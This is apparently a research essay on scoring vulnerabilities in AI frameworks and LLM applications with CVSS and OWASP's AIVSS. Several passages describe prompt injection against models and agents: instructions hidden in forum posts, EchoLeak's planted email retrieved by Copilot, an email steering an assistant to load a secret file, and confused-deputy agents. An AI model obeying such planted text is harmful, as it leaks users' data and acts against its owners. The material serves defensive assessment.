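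The other way to restore differences in scores is to let a model's documented uses narrow the reasonable worst case. This works well for specialised models. Suppose a developer offers a model only for labelling forum posts acceptable or unacceptable, and applications use only that label. An attacker who hides instructions in a post can cause a wrong label, which is a low integrity impact and scores 5.3. The scorer doesn't have to assume the model runs a shell, because few informed people would consider that an ordinary use.

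Documentation is a weaker basis for scoring general models. A developer that sells a model for agents can't sensibly prohibit agents. A warning to keep untrusted text away from them would be as hard to follow as LangChain's advice about trusted input. If a line in the documentation were enough to lower a score, developers would have a reason to prohibit everything. Under the CVE Program's rule on default settings, CNAs are to consider general knowledge and common use cases as well as documentation. A scorer could apply the same safeguard to models, and count a prohibited use if the developer's own examples show how to do it.

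Even when documented uses give two models different scores, the difference reflects how people use them. Two general models with the same documentation would both score 9.8, no matter how much better one resisted attack.

Memorised data and backdoors don't have this problem to the same extent. One model may have memorised a customer database that another never saw, so a vulnerability record about it identifies a specific flaw. The reasonable worst case is also easier to choose, because anyone who can query the model can try to extract the data, whether or not the application has tools. If attackers can recover only random fragments, the confidentiality impact is low and the score is 5.3. If they can reliably extract working credentials or a named person's records, the impact is high and the score is 7.5. Both scores assume a public service with no login.

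A backdoor's score depends on the application, and for a general model it would again reach 9.8. But a record that names the poisoned weights is useful whatever the score, because operators can check whether they have that file and remove it.

### Scoring only the application: EchoLeak

The simplest alternative is to leave the base model unscored and score each product that uses it. Microsoft did this for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and documents. An attacker with no account could exploit the flaw to disclose information over a network. The record lists Copilot as the affected product and doesn't mention its base model.

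OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 when it published the record in June 2025. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the same score after Microsoft updated the record in February 2026. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5 and marks it "Primary". The NVD normally uses that label for its own scores, so the 7.5 is probably the NVD's.

Both vectors assume a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction, with high impact on confidentiality and none on availability. They differ on two metrics:

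| Version of the vector | Scope | Integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by Intruder | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| With only integrity changed | Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| With only scope changed | Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Microsoft's | Changed | Low | 9.3 |

The 7.5 vector is identical to the mail assistant's above. Microsoft's base metrics match those GitHub chose for LangChain's serialization flaw, where the NVD also disagreed about scope.

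The short public description covers only disclosure, so it supports 7.5 better. To justify 9.3, Microsoft would have to name the second security authority and say what the attacker could alter. The record contains no reason for either value, though Microsoft may have good ones because, unlike outsiders, it knows how Copilot connects to mail and documents.

The user interaction value in both vectors is questionable. According to a social media post on Intruder's page, the malicious email sits unread until somebody asks Copilot a routine question, and Copilot then retrieves it. If so, somebody other than the attacker takes part, though the attacker doesn't have to trick them. Setting the metric to "required" would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and the other score to 6.5. Version 4.0's middle value for user interaction would fit this case better.

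Scorers still disagreed by almost two points when they scored the application. But they disagreed about the design of one product, and Microsoft could settle that by publishing a few more details. A CNA couldn't settle what all the applications built on a base model might do in the same way. Intruder's page also shows that Microsoft tagged the flaw as affecting only a hosted service. Microsoft runs that service, so its scorer could look at the actual deployment instead of assuming one.

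This approach has a drawback. If a new injection technique works unusually well on one model, every developer whose product uses the model has to discover and score the problem separately, and small developers may never do so. A public notice about the model, without a CVSS score, would warn them. CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks already work roughly like that.

### Vendors' own severity classes

Microsoft also gives each flaw a severity label, separate from the CVSS score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.3 and a Microsoft severity of "Critical" for a later Copilot flaw with the same vector as Microsoft's EchoLeak score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) also lists "Critical" for a flaw in Copilot's business chat, although its CVSS score of 7.5 is only in the high band.

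Microsoft's label therefore doesn't simply follow the CVSS bands. Microsoft may treat any flaw that lets a stranger read a customer's private data through Copilot as critical, which would be a sensible policy for a company that has to decide what to fix first. But a label comes without a vector, so readers can't see what it is based on or adjust it for their own use.

Like a product's CVSS score, the label is based on a deployment the vendor already knows, so neither the reader nor the vendor has to assume one. A vendor using this kind of label for a base model that other companies build on would again have to assume a deployment, and without a vector the assumption would be even harder to see. CERT/CC's "low severity" rating for the jailbreaks has this drawback, though the words "on their own" suggest that CERT/CC assumed a chatbot with nothing else attached.

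### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system specifically for AI agents. The current version, v0.8, dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Spektion, a security company, still described the system as early-stage in mid-2026.

AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

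- how far it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how far natural language controls it
- how much it relies on context from its surroundings
- how unpredictable its behaviour is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it remembers
- whether it can take on other identities
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

The factors add up to a maximum of 10, and the score follows from two equations:

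```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP uses 0.97 by default because anyone can reuse a prompt injection without compiling code. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

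AIVSS asks for a deployment, since nobody can fill in the ten factors without describing a particular agent. It doesn't do much to separate dangerous agents from each other, however, because the uplift can use only the space left between the CVSS score and 10. The first two rows below are OWASP's own examples, and the other two apply its equations to a flaw that scores 9.3:

| Flaw and agent | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS, weak defences | AIVSS, strong defences |
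|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's instructions misuse an agent's tools | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Agent keeps administrator credentials from an old session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Flaw in an agent with limited abilities | 9.3 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Same flaw in a highly autonomous agent | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

More than doubling the factor sum adds only 0.3 to the score of the 9.3 flaw. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent, so the scores for the two agents in the last rows are equivalent. The mitigation factor matters far more. It is 0.67 for an agent with strong defences, which caps the score at 6.7, or medium, even if attackers are actively exploiting the flaw. OWASP calls this value provisional and says it will adjust it as organisations report results.

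The system also counts some things twice. In the tool misuse example, the CVSS score already includes high impacts on other systems because the agent has access to internal development tools. The assessor then adds a full point each for the agent's tools and its connections to other agents. If the assessor instead started from a base model's worst-case score, that score would already include shell access, and the ten factors would count it again.

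That example is also odd because its vector records active user interaction, although the attacker enters the instructions directly and the explanation doesn't mention a second person. With user interaction set to "none", the CVSS score would be 10.0, and the agent's abilities could add nothing to it.

The equations can also make a harmless flaw look serious. If an agent contains a flawed library but never calls the faulty function, the CVSS score is 0. With a factor sum of 8, AIVSS adds 7.8 and rates the flaw high. A careful assessor would stop at the CVSS score of 0, but OWASP's published procedure doesn't include that step.

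None of the ten AIVSS factors measures how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. The factor for unpredictable behaviour comes closest, but it mostly concerns variation in the agent's output and the guardrails around it. Two models that differ greatly in how well they resist such instructions could therefore get the same score in the same agent, unless the assessor counted the better model's training as a mitigation. AIVSS may still help assessors decide which of an agent's abilities to restrict, and OWASP recommends looking at the individual factors for that purpose.

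### Model, application and authority together

Natanzi and Tang argue, without calculating a score, that a weakness in a language model depends on where its data comes from, which boundaries the application enforces and what authority the user has given it. The same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They consider the most dangerous pattern to be the "confused deputy", in which an agent reads an attacker's content and then uses its owner's authority to do what the attacker wants.

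*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach. It assigns each threat a severity level and records which kinds of system the threat applies to, such as a chatbot, an application with a built-in model or an agent. The design choices it examines include where the prompts come from and what resources the model can access.

This account requires the scorer to describe the deployment in more detail than AIVSS does, and it's a better guide to filling in a CVSS vector. Knowing who can supply text to the model lets a scorer set the attack vector, privileges required and user interaction. The data the application can read determines the confidentiality impact, and the actions it can take determine the integrity and availability impacts. The three applications in the example differ only in what they can read and do, which is enough to move the score from 0.0 to 9.8.

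Without a number, though, the account can't be used in scanners or to set deadlines for fixes. It also depends on information that application makers rarely publish. Natanzi and Tang propose extending model cards, the documents that describe a model's training and performance, into "security cards" that also list tool privileges, known limitations and intended deployment boundaries. The developer of a general base model could fill in the limitations and intended uses, but only the maker of each application knows which tools the model can use.

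## Stating the assumption and checking another scorer's number

Most of the scorers in the cases so far published a vector without saying which deployment they assumed. Readers can sometimes work it out, as with PyTorch's loading flaw, but several deployments can produce the same vector, and no vector shows which uses of a library are safe. A few sentences in the vulnerability's description can state both the assumed deployment and the safe uses.

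### What to write in the record

FIRST asks scorers to state their assumptions but doesn't prescribe a format. A usable record for a library flaw contains:

- the full vector, including the CVSS version
- the assumed deployment, in enough detail for operators to compare it with their own
- the preconditions, including any that the vector can't express, such as an optional mode
- the uses that the flaw doesn't affect, and why

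For the LMCache flaw, the statement could read as follows, with each vector described in words where the record would give the full string:

> The score is 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 (a low-complexity network attack without privileges or user interaction, with unchanged scope and three high impacts), assuming an LMCache server in multiprocess mode that listens on an address other machines can reach, as in the project's Kubernetes example. An attacker needs only a network connection to the server. The attacker's code runs with the server's privileges, which are root in the official container images. If the server accepts connections only from its own machine, the attacker needs an account there, and the score is 7.8 (the same vector, but with a local attacker who has low privileges). LMCache running inside a single vLLM process never opens the port, so this flaw doesn't affect it.

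The statement has to go in the free-text description because advisories have no field for it. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) list the structured fields in GitHub's advisories, including the affected package, version range, severity and type of weakness. They found none that shows whether a language model is involved in the attack.

The example gives two scores, but FIRST's rule on multiple base scores mentions only differences between versions, platforms or operating systems. If a flaw gives an anonymous network attacker full control of a program on Linux but only crashes it on Windows, the publisher can list 9.8 for Linux and 7.5 for Windows. A publisher giving only one score must use 9.8, which is 2.3 points too high for Windows users.

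LMCache's two scores apply to the same version on the same platform, so the cautious solution is to enter 9.8 as the record's score and mention 7.8 only in the description, as above. The requirement to use the highest score applies only to scores for deployments that the scorer hasn't rejected as unreasonable.

### Who checks scores now

Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to give every submitted CVE its own severity score in the NVD, even if the CNA had already supplied one. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do this. Anyone can still email the NVD to request a separate score for a flaw. NIST said submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. It analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

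Many open-source flaws had no NVD score even before the change. Techzine's *AI hallucinates in 28 percent of dependency upgrades* reports an estimate of 65 percent from Sonatype, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

NIST also stopped trying to analyse every record in detail. According to Black Duck's *NVD Changes 2026* (2026), it now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and flaws in software that the US government uses or that a US executive order defines as critical. NIST announced no exception for these groups when it stopped adding second scores, so the NVD could analyse a priority flaw and still show only the CNA's score. CISA adds scores mainly to records that lack one. Linux distributors such as Red Hat also publish ratings, but for their own products.

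Users therefore lose a second opinion on the assumed deployment. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 10/09/2025* (2025) shows how often a second scorer can disagree with GitHub, which scored the LangChain, Starlette and PyTorch flaws. NVD analysts checked 40 of GitHub's records, which were not limited to AI software, and agreed on 238 of 320 metric values, or 74.4 percent. Only three of the 40 vectors matched completely.

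In two of those records, GitHub had given a library flaw a local attack vector, and the NVD changed the vector to network, citing FIRST's library rule. That was the only change for CVE-2025-58759, and it raised the score from 5.1 to 6.5. For CVE-2025-58758, the NVD also added a low availability impact, and the two changes together raised the score from 5.1 to 7.3, moving the flaw from medium to high severity.

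The second reading was not always better. The NVD changed both attack vectors because it was "unclear" whether a program could expose the library to a network. FIRST's rule requires analysts to judge what programs would reasonably do, and an analyst who doesn't know hasn't made that judgment. On scope, the NVD resolved its doubts in the opposite direction, replacing GitHub's "changed" with "unchanged" in nine records because it couldn't identify a security boundary that the damage crossed.

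Still, readers could compare two vectors side by side and see where the assumptions differed, as they did on scope in LangChain's scores of 9.3 and 8.2. If a record has only one vector and no stated assumption, readers may not realise that another competent scorer could have chosen differently.

### How often scorers disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how consistently people score the same flaw. They recruited 196 people who use CVSS at work and gave each of them four written descriptions from a set of eight. They concentrated on three metrics and took the correct values from FIRST's worked examples:

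| Flaw | Correct value | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, triggered by a malicious download | Attack vector network | About 70% |
| Adobe Acrobat, triggered by a malicious document | Attack vector local | About 60% |
| Malicious script that runs when a victim follows a link | User interaction required | 76% |
| Malicious script stored on a web page | User interaction required | 58% |

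Scorers of model loaders face the same choice between local and network as in the first two rows. Results were worse for Scope, where about 60 percent of participants chose "unchanged" and 40 percent chose "changed" for each of five flaws, regardless of which was correct.

Nine months later, 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them changed a severity rating. That figure is a little misleading, because half of the repeated items were missing protections or minor disclosures, which some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. For the other two items, 41 percent of participants changed their rating of the stored script and 44 percent changed their rating of the Acrobat flaw. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them.

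The study may understate the disagreement over libraries. Wunder and colleagues left out attack complexity, privileges required and the three impact metrics because these depend heavily on context. Participants still had to fill them in, and they complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, compared with 8 times for attack vector. Someone scoring a flaw in a library has even less context, because the impact depends on an unknown host application. The participants were also volunteers, and none of the eight flaws was in AI software.

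An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, found that 38 percent of participants' scores under version 2.0 fell in a different severity band from the NVD's.

Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, examined published scores instead. They found 44,180 CVEs that both a CNA and the NVD had scored under version 3.1 by January 2025. The two scores differed for 26,931 (61 percent) of the 43,997 CVEs they analysed statistically. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the NVD sometimes accepted a CNA's score without adding its own. Counting every CNA score without an NVD counterpart as agreement lowers the figure to about 37 percent.

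The scores differed most in attack complexity, user interaction and impact. Some of these differences were not errors. One CNA told the researchers that it scores flaws lower when its own product turns on a security feature by default. Its scores were in effect for that product, so they shouldn't be expected to match the NVD's scores for the original software.

But a single scorer can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's CVEs that had the same description, weakness type and product. In 75 of the 159 groups, Microsoft had given the CVEs different vectors. Companies reuse description templates, so Microsoft may have had good reasons for the differences, but a reader couldn't find those reasons in the descriptions.

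Longer descriptions went with slightly less disagreement between the CNA and the NVD. Each extra word lowered the odds of a difference by about 0.2 percent, which the researchers call negligible. An extra 100 words, roughly the length of the LMCache statement, would lower the odds by about 18 percent. This is only a correlation, and the researchers counted words without checking the content of the descriptions. It fits the NVD's practice of assuming the worst about missing details.

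Shifat and colleagues studied AI software specifically, but they didn't test whether scorers agree. They collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. Their severity counts add up to 296, perhaps because one advisory covers two package registries:

| Severity | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 59 | 20% |
| High | 133 | 45% |
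| Moderate | 86 | 29% |
| Low | 18 | 6% |

About two-thirds were rated high or critical. Scorers may have assumed a bad deployment, but the flaws may also really be serious, since the most common types in the sample were code injection, command injection and unsafe decoding of data. The researchers didn't check whether the ratings were right or compare them with ratings for other software. The sample also includes 35 advisories for packages with little connection to language models. The evidence that scorers disagree over AI frameworks therefore still comes from individual cases such as LangChain and Starlette, which can't show how common such disagreement is.

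### Three disputes over library scores

Daniel Stenberg develops curl, a data transfer tool and library that he says has more than twenty billion installations. The curl project rates its flaws on its own four-level scale and publishes no CVSS scores. It rated CVE-2024-11053 as low. According to Heise's *Vulnerability assessment*, CISA then added a score of 9.1 to the record and lowered it to 3.4 after Stenberg protested.

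Stenberg argues that CVSS works only when the scorer knows exactly how people use the software. Gooding (2025), in *cURL Project and Go Security Teams Reject CVSS as Broken*, quotes a good reply from a commenter, who asked why the curl team trusted its own guesses when it could not control how people use curl. A "low" rating also depends on an assumed use, and FIRST's library rule at least specifies which use to assume.

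Stenberg's other complaint, that outsiders score code they don't understand, is stronger. A cut of 5.7 points after one protest suggests that CISA hadn't studied the flaw closely. But CISA scores curl's flaws because it treats records without a score as incomplete. The curl project is a CNA, so it could publish its own vector with a sentence about the assumed use, and since April NIST doesn't routinely add a second score. Stenberg would have to use a system he distrusts, but he would choose the assumed deployment himself instead of leaving it to someone who knows the code less well.

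The maintainer of node-ip, a small JavaScript library, objected to a critical rating for CVE-2023-42282. The library's `isPrivate()` and `isPublic()` functions check whether an internet address belongs to a private network, and they got some wrong. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes the maintainer's argument that these functions rarely receive input from users, because addresses usually come from the operating system. Users replied with examples of applications that the flaw would expose, and the maintainer archived the project.

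Under FIRST's test, the scorer should assume untrusted input even if it is rare. A developer could naturally call `isPublic()` to decide whether a server should fetch an address that a stranger supplied.

The maintainer would have had a better case against the impact values. With scope unchanged, a version 3.1 score can't reach 9.0 unless at least two of the three impacts are high. A wrong answer about an address lets an attacker reach whatever the application was protecting. The library's scorer would need a reason to be confident that it was valuable enough to justify two high impacts.

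The third dispute was about which software a record should name. Google's libwebp library decodes images, much like the library in FIRST's example. In September 2023 Google published a memory flaw in libwebp as CVE-2023-4863 but described it as a flaw in the Chrome browser. Many other programs contain libwebp, and critics pointed out that the developers and users of those programs had little reason to look at a Chrome record. Google then issued CVE-2023-5129 for the library itself, with a score of 10.0. That record was soon withdrawn as a duplicate, and the original description now names libwebp as well.

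The critics were right, since a scanner that looks for libwebp needs a record that names it. But the library's score shouldn't replace the browser's. The NVD gave the Chrome record 8.8, which assumes that somebody opens a malicious page. On a server that converts uploaded images, the attack works without that step, so the library's reasonable worst case is 9.8. Google would also have had to show that the damage crossed a security boundary to justify 10.0.

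### Records of flaws that don't exist

In July 2026 somebody published a batch of advisories for SQLite, a database library that runs inside other programs, and several received critical scores. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports JFrog's conclusion that 54 of the 55 advisories from the same GitHub account were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified its CVE details.

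JFrog tested six of the SQLite records by comparing their claims with the source code and running the supplied attack code against the listed versions. None of the attacks worked. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in that version. Another described a function that SQLite's developers added two years later. Berger also cites a tool that classified the advisories as AI-generated, but such tools are unreliable, and the source code is much better evidence.

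The NVD and CISA both treated these flaws as critical. Their agreement meant little, because a scorer can fill in a vector from a convincing description without checking that the code exists. Red Hat first scored one of the invented flaws, CVE-2026-51302, at 10.0 and then lowered it to 7.6. According to Security.NL's *'Kritiek beveiligingslek' in SQLite blijkt door AI gehallucineerd te zijn*, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre issued and later withdrew a warning about the same record.

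Someone who looked at the code could reject such a report quickly. Nair (2026) opened a ticket for another of the flaws on Red Hat's bug tracker on the morning of 28 July. Less than five hours later, Petr Khartskhaev closed it and called the report "completely bogus".

MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, had issued the records itself. SQLite's creator wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE never contacted the project's developers. Coopersmith (2026) reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings. The invented flaws were not in AI software, but somebody could do the same to an AI framework.

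### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Confirm that the flaw exists.** Find the cited function and lines in the stated version. Look for a fix in the project's history and a notice from its maintainers, and run any supplied attack code in an isolated environment. A missing notice alone proves little, because outsiders often publish CVEs without telling the maintainers.
2. **Check which software the record names.** A score for a browser or server may not suit the library inside it.
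3. **Recalculate the score from the vector.** Note the CVSS version, and don't compare a version 3.1 score directly with a version 4.0 score.
4. **Find the assumed deployment.** If the description doesn't state one, work out who sends the data, whether they log in and whether anybody else has to act. Mark the result as your own inference.
5. **Ask whether that deployment is ordinary.** Look at the project's defaults, examples and warnings, and at applications that use the feature.
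6. **Test every value against the same deployment.**
7. **Subtract what the attacker could already do.** SQLite's developers point out that anyone who can run arbitrary database commands can already overload the system, so a bug that lets the same person crash it adds no new denial of service.
8. **Ask for evidence of each impact.** If scope is changed, name the boundary that the damage crosses. Leave out any harm that requires a second flaw.
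9. **Compare other published scores metric by metric.** First check that they cover the same software. Where two scorers differ, look for the fact about the deployment that would decide between them.
10. **Ask the CNA to publish the missing assumption.** If its answer doesn't settle the matter, request a separate score from the NVD.

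## Rescoring the flaw for one product or installation

A library's score is based on an assumed deployment. The maker of a product that uses the library, or an operator who runs that product, can replace the assumption with facts. FIRST tells them to recalculate the score but doesn't say in what order to gather the information they need.

### The procedure

1. Confirm that the product contains the component in an affected version.
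2. Find out whether the product calls the flawed function, either directly or through another library.
3. Trace whether an attacker's data can reach that call.
4. Record who can send the data, from where, and whether they have to log in or get somebody else to act.
5. List what the process can read, change or run.
6. Reset the metrics and recalculate the score.

If the answer at step 2 or 3 is a reliable "no", all three impacts are none and the score is 0. If the component is missing, the product isn't affected and needs no score. Step 4 supplies the attack vector, privileges required and user interaction. Step 5 supplies the impacts and, under version 3.1, scope. Attack complexity usually keeps the library's value, because it depends mostly on the flaw itself.

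The scorer should start from the library's vector and change a value only when a fact about the product justifies it. If nobody can establish who sends the data, the scorer should keep the library's value. Otherwise the products that their makers understand least would get the lowest scores.

### LangChain's file-reading flaw in three applications

LangChain can build a prompt (the text given to a model) from a configuration that names other files. CVE-2026-34070 is a path traversal flaw in this feature that lets an attacker name a file outside the folder the developer intended. According to MITRE's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026), versions before 1.2.22 didn't check the file paths in the configuration. If an application passes a configuration that a user can influence to `load_prompt()` or `load_prompt_from_config()`, the user can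 read files on the host, limited only by file extension (.txt for templates, and .json or .yaml for examples).

GitHub issued the record and scored the flaw 7.5. Its version 3.1 vector describes a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction, leaves scope unchanged, and has a high impact on confidentiality but no other impact. Red Hat's entry in the same record has the same vector. NIST's *CVE-2026-34070 Detail* shows no version 4.0 score from the NVD. The high confidentiality impact is reasonable despite the limit on file extensions, because developers often keep passwords and access keys in JSON and YAML files.

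Even the first step of the procedure takes some care here. The CVE record names the affected product as "langchain", but the fix was released in `langchain-core`, a separate package, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) lists the flaw under that package. CodSpeed's *fix(core)*, a page of speed tests for the change, shows that LangChain's developers also merged the fix into the older 0.3 line. A repaired copy can therefore have a version number below 1.2.22, and a scanner that compares only version numbers would still report it as vulnerable.

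Suppose three applications contain a vulnerable copy. The first is a public website for testing prompts. A visitor submits a configuration, and the site passes it to `load_prompt_from_config()` and displays the resulting prompt. The second offers the same feature, but only to customers logged in to an ordinary account. The third is a support chatbot whose developers wrote its prompts directly in their code, so nothing in it calls either function.

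| | Public prompt tester | Tester for logged-in customers | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the flawed function | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can send a configuration | Anyone | Account holders | Nobody |
| Privileges required | None | **Low** | None |
| Confidentiality | High | High | **None** |
| Impact | 3.595 | 3.595 | 0 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 2.835 | 3.887 |
| Score | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

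Bold type marks the values that differ from GitHub's vector, and the other six metrics are the same in every column. The public tester matches the deployment that GitHub's vector implies, so its score doesn't change. For the second application, impact and exploitability add up to 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5 and lowers the flaw from high to medium severity. The chatbot scores 0 because the flaw has no impact there.

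The 6.5 score applies only if the login is a real obstacle. If anyone can open an account in a minute, the maker should leave Privileges Required at None and publish 7.5.

Step 5 can also change the score. If the public tester runs in a container where the only .txt, .json and .yaml files it can open are harmless, the confidentiality impact is low and the score is 5.3. If only administrators can submit configurations, and they can already read every file on the host, they gain nothing from the flaw and the score is 0.

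### The maker's score and the operator's

All of these are product scores, so the maker still has to allow for settings that customers might reasonably choose. *SCARVA* (2026), which presents a tool for assessing flaws in C and C++ components, gives the example of MongoDB, a database that contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli. MongoDB's own code can reach the vulnerable code, but the default configuration never selects it. MongoDB's maker couldn't publish a score of 0 on that basis alone, because customers might turn the option on. An operator who has left it off could set the impacts to none in the environmental score.

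The operator should start from the maker's vector if there is one, because it already reflects how the product uses the library. Suppose a company runs the tester for logged-in customers inside a restricted network reached through a VPN. The attack vector becomes adjacent, and the score falls from 6.5 to 5.7. If the server also holds medical records, the operator can mark confidentiality as highly important. Version 3.1 then multiplies the confidentiality weight of 0.56 by 1.5, and the environmental score rises to 7.5. This is higher than the product score because a leak would do more harm, even though fewer people can attack this installation than the maker assumed.

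Vendors don't always publish a separate score for each product. Red Hat's entry for CVE-2026-34070 lists components of Ansible Automation Platform, OpenShift AI and OpenShift Lightspeed as affected, with one vector for all of them. It lists another OpenShift AI component, for the MLflow toolkit, as unaffected but gives no reason. A customer can act on that listing but can't tell which changes to the product would make the component affected.

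Makers can publish such verdicts in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a standard format that software can use to check whether a flaw affects a product. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, point out that VEX only communicates the verdict, so the maker still has to do the analysis. According to Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026), in *CAPE*, fewer than 5 percent of advisories come with a VEX statement. Most operators therefore have to ask the maker or investigate for themselves.

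### Why LLM applications are harder to trace

A scorer can follow data through an ordinary web application from a form to the function that uses it. But an LLM application may put the model between the two, and the model's output can carry an attacker's text into a function that never receives user input directly.

Suppose the company behind the logged-in prompt tester adds an assistant that reads incoming emails, writes a prompt configuration from each one, loads it and replies with the result. A stranger can send an email that makes the model put the path of a secret file in the configuration. The attacker no longer needs an account, so the score goes back up to 7.5. If an employee has to ask the assistant to handle each email, user interaction becomes "required" and the score is 6.5. This is the same score as when the attacker needed an account, but now anyone with an email address could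 attack. The maker should therefore record who could attack as well as the score.

A cautious scorer treats a model's output as the attacker's data whenever an attacker can supply any of the model's input. That input includes retrieved documents, tool results and anything the application saved from earlier conversations.

Agents make step 2 harder as well. A developer gives an agent functions as tools, and the model chooses among them while the program runs, so there may be no line of code that calls the flawed function by name. The scorer should assume that the agent can call every tool it has, because an attacker might be able to make it call one that it never picked in testing.

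The LangChain flaw gives no extra access to an attacker who controls an agent that can run any Python code. The attacker could have the agent import LangChain and call the flawed function, but the agent can already open any file the process can read. The danger comes from letting the agent run code, which the maker should assess separately.

Permissions also change after release. The support chatbot's score of 0 is correct only until somebody gives the chatbot a tool that loads saved prompts. In some products an administrator could do this from a settings page, without installing a new version. A maker who publishes a score of 0 should list the tools and permissions the score assumes.

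### When to score again

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new or older version of the product or component | Whether the flawed code is present and the product calls it |
| A plugin or library that uses the component | Whether it calls the flawed function |
| A new source of text for the model, such as email or web pages | Who can send data, and whether they need an account |
| A new tool for an agent, or one fewer approval step | Calls, user interaction and impacts |
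| A change to logins, firewalls or network access | Attack vector and privileges required |
| New credentials, file access or privileges for the process | Impacts and scope |
| A revised CVE record | Affected functions and ways to reach them |

Replacing the model matters if the earlier score relied on the old model's resistance to prompt injection, which was a weak basis for a low score.

An application can still be vulnerable after a fix is installed. LangChain's fix rejects absolute paths and paths that lead out of a folder, but Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* notes that developers can turn the check off with `allow_dangerous_paths=True`. The option is meant for trusted input, and a developer who used it on strangers' configurations would make the attack possible again, even though a scanner would report the fixed version.

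Switching to different functions can also invalidate an old score. LangChain has deprecated the functions with the path-traversal flaw, and Red Hat recommends using `dumpd()`, `dumps()`, `load()` and `loads()` instead. LangChain's earlier serialization flaw, CVE-2025-68664, was in those replacements. An application that scored 0 for that flaw because it never called them would no longer score 0 if it switched to them on a release without the serialization fix.

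Makers can catch most of these changes if they save each score with a short list of the code version, settings, data sources and agent tools it was based on, and compare that list with each new release.

### How often applications reach the flawed code

The most relevant study for AI software is by Podder and colleagues, who scanned 30 open-source projects, most of them AI applications such as AutoGen, Langflow and OpenHands. The scanner reported 6,138 vulnerabilities. For 2,656 of them (43.3 percent), the researchers' tool found no path from the application's starting points to the vulnerable component.

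The proportion averaged 27.4 percent across the 18 Python projects and about 53 percent across the 12 TypeScript or JavaScript projects, whose installations often include build tools that the finished program never uses. Among individual projects, it was 0 percent for the browser-automation agent browser-use, 3.8 percent for Open WebUI and 53.4 percent for AutoGen.

These figures don't show how many of the flaws would score 0. The tool looked for a path to the component, not to the flawed function inside it, so it could count a flaw as reachable in the support chatbot just because the chatbot uses LangChain for something else. Such errors make the share of harmless reports look too small. The tool could also miss a real path, which would inflate that share. Podder and colleagues had no expert verdicts to check for either error.

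Studies that check whether the function itself is reachable can give very different results. Podder and colleagues cite earlier research on Java in which only 11 to 13 percent of vulnerabilities were reachable by that measure. Java programs and Python agents differ too much for that range to apply directly, but it shows how much the percentage depends on what researchers count as reachable.

Zhou and colleagues studied 2,414 open-source repositories in four programming languages. In a subset they checked by hand, 92.0 percent of the scanner's reports were false alarms, mainly because the application never used the vulnerable code. Checking function calls removed 61.9 percent of the false alarms. Out of 1,000 reports, that would leave about 350 false alarms and at most 80 real problems, so roughly four in five of the remaining reports would still be false. Finding a function call is therefore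 not enough to justify keeping the library's score.

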